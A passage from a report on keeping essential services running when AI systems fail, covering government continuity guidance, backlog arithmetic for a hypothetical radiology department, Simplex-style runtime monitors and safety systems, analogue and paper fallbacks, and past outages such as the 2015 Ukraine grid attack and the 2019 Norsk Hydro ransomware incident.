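| Australian Signals Directorate, October 2025 | Australian infrastructure operators, in a crisis or conflict | 3 months |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, April 2026 | Canadian infrastructure operators, in a severe cyber incident | Up to 3 months |
| CISA, May 2026 | US infrastructure operators, in a geopolitical conflict | Weeks to months |

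Australia's three-month figure is a planning device and doesn't appear to be based on records of how long past disruptions lasted. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate says that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would hurt. The long horizon is meant to make companies work out which systems they really need and to prepare them better in case a crisis lasts six months. The Canadian centre says that traditional continuity plans assume short disruptions. Neither the Australian nor the American programme is binding.

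The agencies wrote this guidance for cyberattacks and war. CISA tells operators to assume that telecommunications, internet and suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers already have some access to their operational technology. In announcing the joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate mentioned that advanced AI makes attackers more capable. The guidance only partly fits the case where an AI system breaks down without being attacked.

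The first two steps carry over almost unchanged, because a hospital needs the same amount of water whether an attacker or a bad model stopped the pumps. CISA wants isolation plans that work without vendor support, remote monitoring or cloud-hosted tools, and a plant that can manage that way for two months can also manage for two months without a supplier's AI that runs elsewhere. The joint guidance also warns that operators will compete for the same vendors, contractors and supplies in a crisis. The same could happen if a widely used medical model failed and every affected hospital tried to hire temporary radiologists in the same week.

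But isolation doesn't test the loss of AI inside the boundary. Melbourne Water's pump program would keep running through three months of isolation at Winneke, so a successful exercise there wouldn't test how well the plant pumps without it. The guidance also concentrates on operational technology, while much of the AI in hospitals, banks and public agencies supports work done on ordinary office computers. According to the joint guidance, complete physical isolation may be impractical for organisations whose core work depends on internet-facing services.

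The horizon may be wrong for AI as well. A supplier's outage often lasts hours, but a model that has been giving wrong answers could be out of use for weeks while engineers find the fault, then retrain and test the model. If a supplier goes out of business, the fallback has to last until the institution has bought and installed a replacement, which could easily take longer than three months. There don't appear to be good figures on how long AI failures in critical services last, so an institution has to estimate each case separately. For a function that AI has made faster, it also has to estimate how much work will pile up while the AI is unavailable.

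### A backlog in a radiology department

Suppose a radiology department receives 400 scans a day, and its staff can read 450 a day with AI and 300 without. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any function that AI speeds up. If the AI is out for five days, the department builds up a backlog of 500 scans. When the AI returns, staff can read only 50 more scans a day than arrive, so they need ten days to catch up, and the five-day outage disrupts the department for 15 days in total.

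In general, let *a* be the number of cases arriving each day, *m* the number staff can handle without AI, *n* the number they can handle with it, and *T* the length of the outage in days. If *m* is less than *a* and *n* is greater than *a*:

Backlog = (*a* − *m*) × *T*

Days to clear it = (*a* − *m*) × *T* ÷ (*n* − *a*)

Recovery time depends heavily on *n* − *a*, the spare capacity in normal operation. If the department could read only 410 scans a day with AI, the same 500 scans would take 50 days to clear, and at 400 a day it would never catch up without extra help.

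Patients' total waiting time grows faster than the backlog. The queue rises to 500 scans over five days and falls to zero over the next ten, so it averages 250 scans for 15 days, or 3,750 days of waiting. Doubling the length of the outage doubles both the peak and the duration of the queue, so the total waiting time quadruples.

Extra staff therefore help more during the outage than after it. Suppose the department can pay for 250 additional readings, at 50 a day. If it uses them during the outage, the backlog peaks at 250 and total waiting time falls to 1,250 days. If it saves them until the AI returns, the backlog clears on the same day, but total waiting time is 2,500 days.

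Now suppose that 60 of each day's 400 scans are urgent. If staff read scans in order of arrival, urgent ones wait as long as the rest, about 15 hours on average over the 15 days and 30 hours at worst. If staff read urgent scans first, they can finish all 60 on the day they arrive and spend the remaining 240 readings on routine scans. The backlog still reaches 500 and takes ten days to clear, but it contains only routine scans. Routine scans then wait nearly 18 hours on average, about two and a half hours longer than if staff read in order of arrival.

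A simple measure of harm weights each day of waiting by the damage it does. If delaying an urgent scan by a day does 20 times as much harm as delaying a routine one, reading urgent scans first cuts the total harm by about 74%. The weight of 20 is a guess, and harm rarely grows in proportion to the delay. A stroke patient, for example, can suffer great harm in the first hour. The benefit also depends on having enough staff to read the urgent scans, which would form their own queue if more than 300 arrived each day.

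Longer outages are harder even with the urgent scans protected:

| Length of outage | Unread scans when it ends | Days to clear them | Longest wait for a routine scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 2 | 7 hours |
| 5 days | 500 | 10 | 1.5 days |
| 30 days | 3,000 | 60 | 9 days |
| 90 days | 9,000 | 180 | 26 days |

If the department decides that every routine scan must be read within a week, its fallback is adequate for just under 24 days. That is comfortably longer than a typical supplier outage but far short of CI Fortify's three months. In a longer outage, the department would have to act before the 24 days ran out, by finding more readers, sending scans elsewhere or asking doctors to order fewer.

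The calculation assumes that staff keep up the same pace for weeks and that the AI returns at full speed. It also assumes that someone knows which scans are urgent. If the AI was sorting them, the department loses the sorting too and needs another method, such as having the doctor who orders a scan mark it as urgent.

Wrong outputs can create a much larger backlog than an outage. If the AI had been missing tumours for ten days before anyone noticed, staff might have to reread all 4,000 scans from that period. If they could fit in 50 extra readings a day, this would take 80 days after the AI was repaired, plus the time needed to clear any backlog from the outage.

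### Functions that can pause

Some functions need no fallback because the institution can stop them and resume later. The Canadian centre asks operators to decide in advance which functions are essential and which they can reduce or pause. The basic test is whether a function's maximum tolerable outage is longer than any outage the institution plans for. Winneke's energy saving passes because the utility can do without it for months and no work piles up.

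Where work does pile up, the backlog formula still applies, with *m* set to zero. An office that receives 100 routine complaints a day and can answer 125 needs four days to catch up for every day it pauses. After a one-week pause, it would need four weeks, but nobody would wait more than about a week if it answered complaints in order of arrival. After a three-month pause, it would need about a year, and the first complainants would wait three months. The same function may therefore need a fallback for a long outage but not for a short one. Timing matters too, since payroll can pause for a week just after payday but not just before it.

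Institutions also need to check how a pause in one function affects other work. If a bank's fraud-screening AI stops, the bank can either hold payments or let them through unchecked. Holding them would stop an essential function, and letting them through could be expensive. The screening therefore needs a fallback even though customers never see it, perhaps fixed rules that block only the largest or most unusual payments.

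A function can also be harder to pause than a plan assumes. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast. The pipeline still worked, but the company shut it down for four days, and fuel ran short. PCAST attributes the decision to fear and a poor understanding of how the company's computers and pipes worked together. A company that plans to pause billing in an emergency should decide beforehand whether it will keep delivering without sending bills, and who has the authority to order this.

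## What can take over when an AI system stops or goes wrong?

A fallback must deliver the minimum service in the conditions that stopped the AI, though it can do less than the AI did. A second AI model can do nearly all of the first one's work, but it may fail for the same reasons. A handwheel on a valve has no software to go wrong, but a worker can turn only one at a time.

The table compares five options, starting with the one that relies most on computing. The times are rough and assume that staff have prepared and practised the switch.

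| Fallback | Time to take over | Capacity | What it may share with the failed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI provider | Seconds to minutes | Near normal, unless many customers switch at once | Internet connection, cloud data centre, input data, similar errors |
| Local AI model | Seconds to minutes | Depends on the machines on site | Input data, local network, power, similar errors |
| Rule-based automation | Milliseconds to minutes | Often full, but less efficient | Sensors, wiring, pumps and valves |
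| People using ordinary software | Minutes to hours | Depends on staff numbers | Records, logins, office network |
| Paper, radio and hand-operated equipment | Minutes to hours | Lowest | Staff, buildings and the machinery itself |

A second AI provider mainly protects against an outage at the first provider or a contract dispute with it. The institution needs software that can send requests to either company, and it has to test its instructions on both models, because two models can respond differently to the same wording. A second provider protects less well against wrong answers, since Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes. Both companies may also rent space in the same cloud data centres. *When banking AI meets cloud failure* (Sandle, 2026) argues that keeping a bank's AI accurate is a smaller engineering challenge than keeping it under control when the infrastructure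 around it breaks. If a large provider goes down, many of its customers will turn to the same few competitors at once. Well-documented cases of a hospital, bank or utility moving an essential service to a second provider are hard to find, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

A local AI model runs on the institution's own machines, so it can keep working when the internet fails and can even run behind an air gap. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system that runs all its AI on one small computer per building, with 15 gigabytes of memory. Every five minutes it forecasts temperatures and recommends a position for each cooling valve. This AI is meant as the main system, not a fallback, and so far the developers have only logged its recommendations, not acted on them. Still, it shows that some useful models need very little computing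 power. Language models usually need much more, so a hospital might have to accept a local model weaker than the one it rents.

Rule-based automation follows fixed instructions, such as starting a second pump when a tank falls below a set level. The local rules at Winneke are an example. Such automation is usually less efficient than AI control, but the loss may be smaller than simulations suggest. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one. In a 90-day simulation, operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for the learned controller and 8.8 for the rule-based one. In a three-day test on the real system, the learned controller cost more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and strayed from its supply target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 for the rule-based one. The test was short, and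 better training might have reversed the result. Still, an operator who has only simulated the AI doesn't yet know how falling back to rules would affect operating costs.

People using ordinary software can handle odd cases that fixed rules would get wrong, but they are slower and depend on the same records and logins as the AI. Many institutions still work this way. ASTP's figures imply that 29% of American hospitals had no predictive AI in their health records in 2024, and their staff presumably scheduled and billed patients with ordinary software. A hospital that has adopted AI since then can go back only if its staff still know how to work without it.

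Of the possible fallbacks, paper, radio and hand-operated equipment share the least with a computer system. In November 2023, a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers attacked the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and shut down one of its systems. Water Online (2025) reports that the authority resumed operations by hand and kept serving the city and three neighbouring townships. Losing a control program to an AI fault would have required much the same work. The article adds that the old analogue equipment in most American water systems makes this switch easy, but warns that the advantage will fade as utilities build new plants.

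An institution can use several of these fallbacks in turn. A water plant might run on fixed rules for the first few hours, call in extra operators if the fault lasts, and send crews out to the valves only if the control network fails too.

### How control passes from the AI

Before a fallback can take over, someone or something has to notice the fault. The simplest check is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check on a neural network balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Every two thousandths of a second, a separate monitor checks whether the network has sent a fresh command. If it hasn't, the monitor can switch to a simpler controller.

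A program can send its heartbeat on time and still be wrong, so engineers also set limits on its output. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes strict limits for power grids. Before carrying out the AI's command, the system estimates the resulting flow on each power line and simulates the effect on the grid's frequency. If a line would exceed its limit, or the frequency would fall far enough to trigger automatic power cuts, a standard controller takes over. The paper argues that this makes the worst case no worse than under current practice. That is true only if the estimate and simulation are accurate, since otherwise a harmful command could pass both checks.

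Limits don't help much when the AI is responding sensibly to bad data. A stuck pressure gauge, for example, can lead it to raise the pressure in small, ordinary-looking steps. Comparing the gauge with an independent sensor reveals the problem, but not which of the two is wrong. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, suggest using three sensors and going with the majority. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Three sensors from the same maker may share a flaw, which would make the benefit much smaller.

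When an AI system stops or goes wrong, the equipment it controls has to move to a safe state or to another controller. Engineers choose between these in advance, because there may be no time to decide during the fault. A delivery robot can stop. A pump can usually hold its last setting for a few minutes, but the reservoir will eventually overflow or run dry if nobody adjusts the pump. An aircraft has no safe state in mid-air, so it needs another controller to keep flying it.

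A controller that takes over may call for a very different setting from the previous one, and a sudden change can damage equipment. For example, a valve that slams shut can send a pressure wave down a pipe. In the hotel system, the AI can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points from the last executed command, whichever controller issued it. If the conventional controller has left a valve 70% open and the AI takes over and calls for 30%, the valve moves to 60%, 50%, 40% and then 30%, one step every five minutes. Engineers can apply the same rule when a fallback takes over from the AI, except in emergencies when the valve has to close at once.

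Many conventional controllers base their corrections partly on the sum of past errors. A controller that keeps adding up errors on standby, when it can't correct them, will overreact once it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the standby controller track the commands the equipment is actually receiving.

Operators have to know when control has passed from one system to another. A useful alarm shows which system is now in control, what triggered the change and what the operators need to do. Lampe and Gold recommend local alarms and a Hand-Off-Auto switch, which lets a worker run a machine manually, stop it or return it to automatic control.

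The AI must meet a stricter limit to regain control than to keep it, or the two controllers may keep swapping. The hotel system demotes its AI automatically when the measured rate of violations reaches 60%. The AI can regain control after at least five hours if its predicted rate is below 40%, or if an operator promotes it. Those limits might be acceptable in a hotel, where a failure leaves a room stuffy, but they would be far too loose for a water plant.

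### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design for this kind of handover, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the process because it performs better. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, stands by, and a monitor switches control between the two.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved that the slow program always sorts correctly, but they can't prove this for the fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items without adding, deleting or changing any, then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct even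 if the fast program fails. Checking also takes much less computation than sorting. For a list of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while a simple sorting method can take about 500,000.

A command to a machine is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. Simplex uses an easier test. The monitor lets a command through if the simple controller could still recover after the machine carries it out, and otherwise rejects it.

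Nesti and colleagues calculate the answer for their pendulum by combining its two angles and two speeds into a single score, **x**ᵀ*P***x**, where **x** is the list of four measurements and *P* is a table of weights. They chose the weights so that the simple controller can recover from any state that scores below 1. The monitor takes control from the neural network when the score reaches 1 and returns it only when the score falls below 0.1. Strictly, the monitor should score the state that the next command would produce, because one bad command could carry the rod past the point of recovery. The researchers skipped this step to save computing time. Their limit was cautious and the problem never arose in their experiments, but they advise other designers to consider it.

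The same reasoning applies to slower processes and human fallbacks. The fallback limits what the AI may do even when everything is working. Suppose a town uses 2 million litres of water an hour, and a crew needs three hours to get the pumps running by hand. An AI that schedules the pumps must then keep at least 6 million litres in the reservoir, even if waiting for cheaper electricity would save money.

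Sha lists three properties engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the software that connects them. The simple component must run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the design is meant to withstand.

The Boeing 777 is Sha's main real-world example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses methods that Boeing developed for the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

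The simple controller offers less than the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The fallback will therefore provide a reduced service, so an institution needs to decide what minimum service it must maintain before it designs the fallback.

### Tests with learned controllers

In the pendulum test, the neural network began to lose control of the rod after a strong push. As planned, the monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the rod and then handed control back to the network. The timing was tight because the controller had to issue a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest round trip to the neural network in 10,000 samples took 3.98 milliseconds.

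Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover that used a neural network to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long. The simple controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres a second near an obstacle and 1 metre a second when it got closer, and stopped it at the shortest distance. After a stop, a person had to acknowledge it before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the controller triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, but the caps slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor.

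The two controllers ran on the same chip, and software called a hypervisor kept them apart. That separation protects the simple controller from an intruder in the neural network's half, but a broken chip would stop both.

A driverless car is a harder case because stopping can be dangerous. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, uses a verified detector to look for obstacles that the car's AI has missed, and brakes to a full stop when it finds one. It may brake for an object in the next lane even when the AI is working properly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, changes this design in two ways. When the AI's plan breaks the safety system's limits, the system sends those limits to the AI and requests a new plan, and it overrides the AI only if the new plan is also unsafe. The safety system also uses the AI's lane detection to ignore obstacles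 that are well out of the car's way.

Safety engineers normally forbid the second change because it lets the safety system rely on the component it guards against. Bansal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the change is acceptable if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. A missed obstacle alone still can't cause a crash. The new design is slightly riskier than the older one if both kinds of detection fail together. For example, if a fault has a 10% chance of passing along each link in the system, the chance of failure with both detectors faulty is 19% without a safety system, 10% with the older design and 10.9% with the new one.

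The proof also bars the safety system from using any AI output that obstacle detection relies on, because one fault could then make both fail. Hospitals and utilities could adopt the same rule for data. If an AI tool cleans up sensor readings before anyone sees them, the fallback should receive the raw readings.

The researchers tested the two changes in separate driving simulators, and their safety guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. Together with the pendulum, the rover and a hotel system that isn't yet in control, this is encouraging but indirect evidence for critical services. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes runtime assurance, the general name for such monitoring, as the missing layer in telephone and data networks run by AI. Several controllers may act on such a network at once, and commands that are safe separately can conflict. Another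 problem is that suppliers may keep the inner workings of an institution's AI secret. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that researchers have extended Simplex to controllers whose inner workings are hidden.

### Safety instrumented systems

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have long used a more drastic protection called a safety instrumented system. This separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches brings a process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, but it is not designed to run the plant well.

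In an example from a manual by the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, a transmitter measures the pressure in a pipe. If the pressure is too high, the safety system cuts the power to a small electrical valve. This releases the air that holds a larger valve in its normal position, and the larger valve moves to its fail-safe position. Because the normal position needs power, a cut cable also moves the larger valve to its fail-safe position.

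The safety system has to stay independent of the main controller because that controller's failure is one of the dangers it protects against. Suppose an AI controller drives the pressure too high once every ten years, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 100. If these failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. But if one in ten of the dangerous episodes comes from a faulty sensor that both systems use, the safety system can't respond to those episodes, and an accident happens about once in 92 years.

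A second copy of the same safety software can fail for the same reason as the first. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-risk engineering work, notes that software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern in digital controls at nuclear plants. The established defence is to use different designs.

Backup safety systems are getting harder to keep independent of the controllers they back up. Lampe and Gold warn that many safety functions are becoming digital, which exposes them to some of the same attacks as those controllers. Idaho National Laboratory's *TAIGR* adds that modern grid relays, devices that detect overloads and other electrical faults, are gaining AI features. An engineer who relies on such a relay as a backup should check whether those features can change its protective settings.

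### Thresholds, bypasses and language models

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners similarly advises operators of operational technology to have a failsafe for every process that uses AI, so that the process can return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies give no figures for the performance and safety thresholds that should trigger this return, since a sensible threshold depends on the process. A water utility might, for instance, return to fixed rules if the flow differs from the AI's prediction by more than 5% for ten minutes. Requiring ten minutes keeps one bad reading from triggering the switch.

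The agencies also tell operators to update their existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Buyers should negotiate for control over when AI features are on, and ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier. They need to check this before purchase because turning off the AI doesn't always restore the old system. For example, if sensor readings reach the control room only through the AI, operators lose those readings when it is switched off.

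The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions, and they also worry that AI can link actions more tightly and so make a cascade more likely. A safety function needs evidence of how it will behave in rare conditions, which language models' large gains in capability in the year since that advice don't provide. A language model could still suggest actions if something simpler decides whether to carry them out. *GURU* proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which AI agents suggest actions, a rules engine checks them and a validated conventional program takes over when necessary.

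The guidance is voluntary. Its most useful advice may be that operators should first ask whether an established technology already meets their needs.

### Analogue backstops

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, promotes an approach called cyber-informed engineering. Its engineers assume that an attacker may get through the digital defences, and they change the physical design to limit the damage. These measures also work when an AI system goes wrong without an attacker. The laboratory prefers to eliminate a hazard, substitute something safer or build in a physical control rather than rely on written procedures, which are cheaper but less effective.

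Lampe and Gold describe three kinds of engineered control. Direct replacement removes a digital function entirely. In a water tank, for example, a float can close the inlet when the tank is full. A redundancy mechanism works alongside the digital function, so that a pump, for instance, runs only if both the controller and a mechanical pressure switch allow it. A boundary mechanism physically limits what the software can do. The classic example is a relief valve, which opens at a fixed pressure.

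Simple wiring isn't always enough to protect a safety cutoff, because the cutoff may still depend on software. *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes a battery in which a sensor sends the temperature as a plain electrical current and a 12-volt signal disconnects an overheating module. Neither signal crosses a computer network, but the battery's management system compares the temperature with a limit stored in its memory, and an attacker or a faulty program could raise that limit. A thermostat that cuts the connection at a fixed temperature would remove this weakness.

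Analogue instruments can also show operators that a screen is wrong. The Stuxnet attack, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, fed false readings to the control room so that everything looked normal. *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* (Buntz, 2018) raises the possibility that hard-wired, software-free vibration sensors could have at least partly thwarted the attack. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) points out that nuclear operators can compare their digital displays with analogue ones in the control room and local ones in the plant. A separate gauge is just as useful when an AI system summarises the plant's condition incorrectly.

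Lampe and Gold suggest that engineers imagine "A Day Without Automation" to find out where they need such controls. They concede that engineered controls are hard to scale because each one tends to suit a particular situation. A float can stop a tank from overflowing, but there is no equivalent for a patient's medical history or a bank balance.

### Paper in a hospital and a bank

A hospital that loses only its AI system rarely has to switch to paper, because its records and ordering software still work. It needs paper when that software also fails or staff can't trust it, as in a serious cyberattack.

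A ward then needs blank forms for orders, test requests, medicines given and nursing notes. They work best if they follow the same order as the screens, so staff don't leave out an allergy or a dose. Each form needs a unique number and space for the patient's name, a second identifier and the time. If an AI tool normally warns nurses that a patient is getting worse, the ward also needs a printed scoring chart that nurses can fill in from the patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure.

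A nurse with only blank forms can't see what a patient is already taking, so the hospital has to save a summary for each patient at regular intervals to a computer that works without the network and has its own printer. If it does this every four hours, a summary may be missing up to four hours of changes, so staff need to ask about recent doses before giving another. The hospital also needs paper copies of phone numbers and dosing tables, and people to carry forms to the laboratory and pharmacy.

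When the computers return, staff have to reconcile the two sets of records. They enter allergies and current medicines first, because doctors will start relying on the screen right away. Each late entry should show when the event happened, not when it was typed, or it may look as if a patient received two doses close together. If a ward writes 300 orders during an outage and each takes three minutes to enter and check, reconciliation takes 15 hours of staff time. AI tools that read the records should stay off until staff have finished, because an alert based on records missing half a day's data could be badly wrong.

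In a bank branch, the main danger is paying out money that a customer doesn't have. Staff need a recent list of balances, numbered receipts and a limit on how much each customer can withdraw during the outage. If 5,000 customers can each take out $200 without a live check, the bank risks at most $1 million. The limit only works if branches can tell each other who has already withdrawn money, by phone or radio if necessary. Large payments need two signatures and a call to the customer on a number the bank already holds.

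Afterwards, staff enter the receipts in order and check that the totals match both the cash in the drawer and the bank's ledger. A missing receipt number points to a lost transaction. Staff must also look for payments that the computer completed just before it failed and someone then repeated on paper.

Paper can't replace a bank's electronic payments. A clerk who needs four minutes for each payment can process 120 in an eight-hour day, so 10,000 payments a day would take 84 clerks. Electronic payments need a digital fallback, and the bank should keep paper for cash, urgent transfers and a record of what it still owes.

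### When the fallback causes the trouble

Every fallback adds parts that can fail, and sometimes it spreads the damage, as automatic rerouting did in Microsoft's November 2026 outage. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes both hardware and software considerably more complex. The link between the rover's two controllers took several attempts to get working properly.

A monitor can also switch to the fallback when nothing is wrong. Suppose an AI system makes a dangerous error on two days a year, and the monitor catches 95% of these errors but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. It will then switch to the fallback about 5.5 times a year, and about two thirds of those switches will be unnecessary. Operators who often see unnecessary switches may start to ignore the monitor or turn it off.

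A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a way to set the rate of missed faults for an AI that controls a local power network. The AI produces an uncertainty score for each situation, and a conventional program takes over when the score is too high. Engineers set the cut-off using situations they already know to be critical. If they accept missing 5% of those situations, they choose the score that the other 95% reach. This limits missed faults in the test data, but not how often harmless situations also score above the cut-off.

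Sha answers the complexity objection by arguing that the fallback has to be simple. Foo's summary of the 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explains that dividing effort between versions of a system can raise or lower its reliability. The key is a simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions. This is a good argument for relief valves, fixed pump rules and verified controllers, but a much weaker one for a second AI provider, which is as complicated as the first.

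Simplicity doesn't prevent false alarms, but designers can reduce the harm they cause. The rover slows down before it stops, and Bansal and colleagues give the AI a chance to correct its plan. In the example with 5.5 switches a year, the monitor is worth having if preventing a real error avoids more than about twice the harm an unnecessary switch causes. At Winneke, an unnecessary switch to the local rules would waste some electricity, so the system can safely switch automatically. Moving a hospital to paper by mistake could delay treatment for hundreds of patients, so a person should normally make that decision.

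## What happened when institutions had to work without their computers?

Power companies, factories and hospitals have had to work without their computers, nearly always because of a cyberattack or an ordinary fault. AI services have also gone down many times, but there appear to be no detailed public accounts of how a hospital, utility or bank kept an essential service going while its AI was unavailable. Most of the evidence therefore comes from cyberattacks.

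### AI outages in 2025 and 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok were all down at once. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to fail together. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, all three were working again by 1:07 p.m. Eastern time. Grok had the longest confirmed outage, at 3 hours and 37 minutes. OpenAI blamed a routing error, but the companies' explanations did not establish whether the failures had a common cause.

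The outages also affected tools that businesses use. Anthropic's list of affected products included its programming agent, Claude Code, and the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. A business that had planned to switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an emergency might have found both unavailable.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists the harm as thousands of people losing access to the services. Another entry, *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), describes a separate failure on June 23, with blank responses and no reported physical harm. AI wrote the summaries in both entries, and a delayed operation or a late payment could easily have gone unnoticed.

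Accounts from businesses are mostly anecdotal. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recalls that when Claude failed on June 2, programmers joked about having to write code themselves. It expects such outages to slow software development and disrupt customer support but doesn't measure either effect.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* reports that Claude was available around 98% of the time in the 90 days to April 30, 2026, which leaves about 43 hours of disruption. PYMNTS also reports that dozens of Baidu's driverless taxis in China temporarily stopped working while in use. This is the closest case to a failure of AI in direct control, but the driving software may not have been at fault, because such vehicles typically depend on cloud-linked systems.

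Short outages may do little harm to institutions that can wait. In the hypothetical radiology department described earlier, staff fall behind by 100 scans a day without AI and catch up by 50 a day once it returns. An outage as long as Grok's would leave them 15 scans behind, which they would clear in about seven hours. A longer outage could be much worse, but none of these events tested an essential service for days or weeks.

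### How a cyberattack differs from an AI failure

Cyberattacks have forced institutions to work without computers for much longer. Many involve ransomware, malicious software that locks an institution's files until it pays. A cyberattack is usually a harsher test than an AI outage, because ransomware often takes away records, email and ordinary software along with any AI, and attackers may also sabotage repairs. A hospital that loses only an AI tool can still look up a patient's allergies. The CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker, but it also disabled whole computers.

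In other respects, a cyberattack is an easier test than an AI failure. Staff generally notice when their screens go blank, but an AI system can give wrong answers for weeks before anyone notices. In the cases below, people still knew how to do much of the computers' work by hand. An institution that has relied on AI for years may no longer have such people.

### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders took control of computers at three regional power companies in Ukraine and used them to open circuit breakers at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with staff. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors. SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, counted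 at least 27 affected substations in their *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), but considered that figure too low. One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, alone reported 30.

The attackers had also planned to slow the repairs. They wiped computers and permanently damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't have closed the breakers remotely even with working screens. They flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls and cut the backup power to a control centre.

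Field crews went to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS reports that all customers had power again within three to six hours. Kyivoblenergo restored power to its 80,000 affected customers in less than three and a half hours. The encyclopedia article *2015 Ukraine power grid hack* puts the undelivered electricity at up to 73 megawatt-hours, which is 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption, or about a third of a kilowatt-hour for each customer who lost power in the attack.

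The companies took much longer to get their normal systems back. According to CISA's account, first published two months after the attack, all three were still operating under constraints. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of what this cost.

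Unusually warm weather made the blackout less dangerous than it might have been. Kyiv averages about −2°C in December, but temperatures that day rose above 10°C across much of the country. Hospitals and important government buildings also had backup generators, and many customers were used to power cuts.

The task also suited a manual fallback because a closed breaker stays closed without instructions from a computer. A crew could restore a line with one action and move on. According to the SANS account, many control systems have failed temporarily without causing a power cut, but a utility more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of its system by hand.

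CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The same plan would also help if an AI controller began giving harmful commands, whether or not an intruder caused it.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Ransomware struck Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, on March 19, 2019. The company had to keep many kinds of plant running without their usual computers, though a window-frame factory is less critical than a hospital. It isolated its plants from one another and refused to pay the attackers.

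The fallback worked much better in some parts of the company than in others. The smelters, which produce the metal, kept running, with more manual work than usual in some places. Extruded Solutions, the division that presses aluminium into shaped parts, fell to about half its capacity in the first days. A week after the attack it was running at 70% to 80%, except for its Building Systems unit, which was still almost at a standstill. Some plants brought back retired workers who remembered how to do the work without computers.

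This difference is probably due largely to how much information each job needed. A smelter makes similar metal from one day to the next, but a plant that makes parts for windows and building fronts has to know what each customer ordered, in which size and by which date. If nobody can find the orders, the plant's skilled workers and working machines are of limited use.

Production recovered over several weeks. Administration took longer, and the company published its first-quarter results about five weeks late. It estimated the financial impact for the first half of 2019 at 550 million to 650 million Norwegian kroner, or roughly $65 million to $75 million. Most of the loss came from Extruded Solutions.

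### Ireland's health service, 2021

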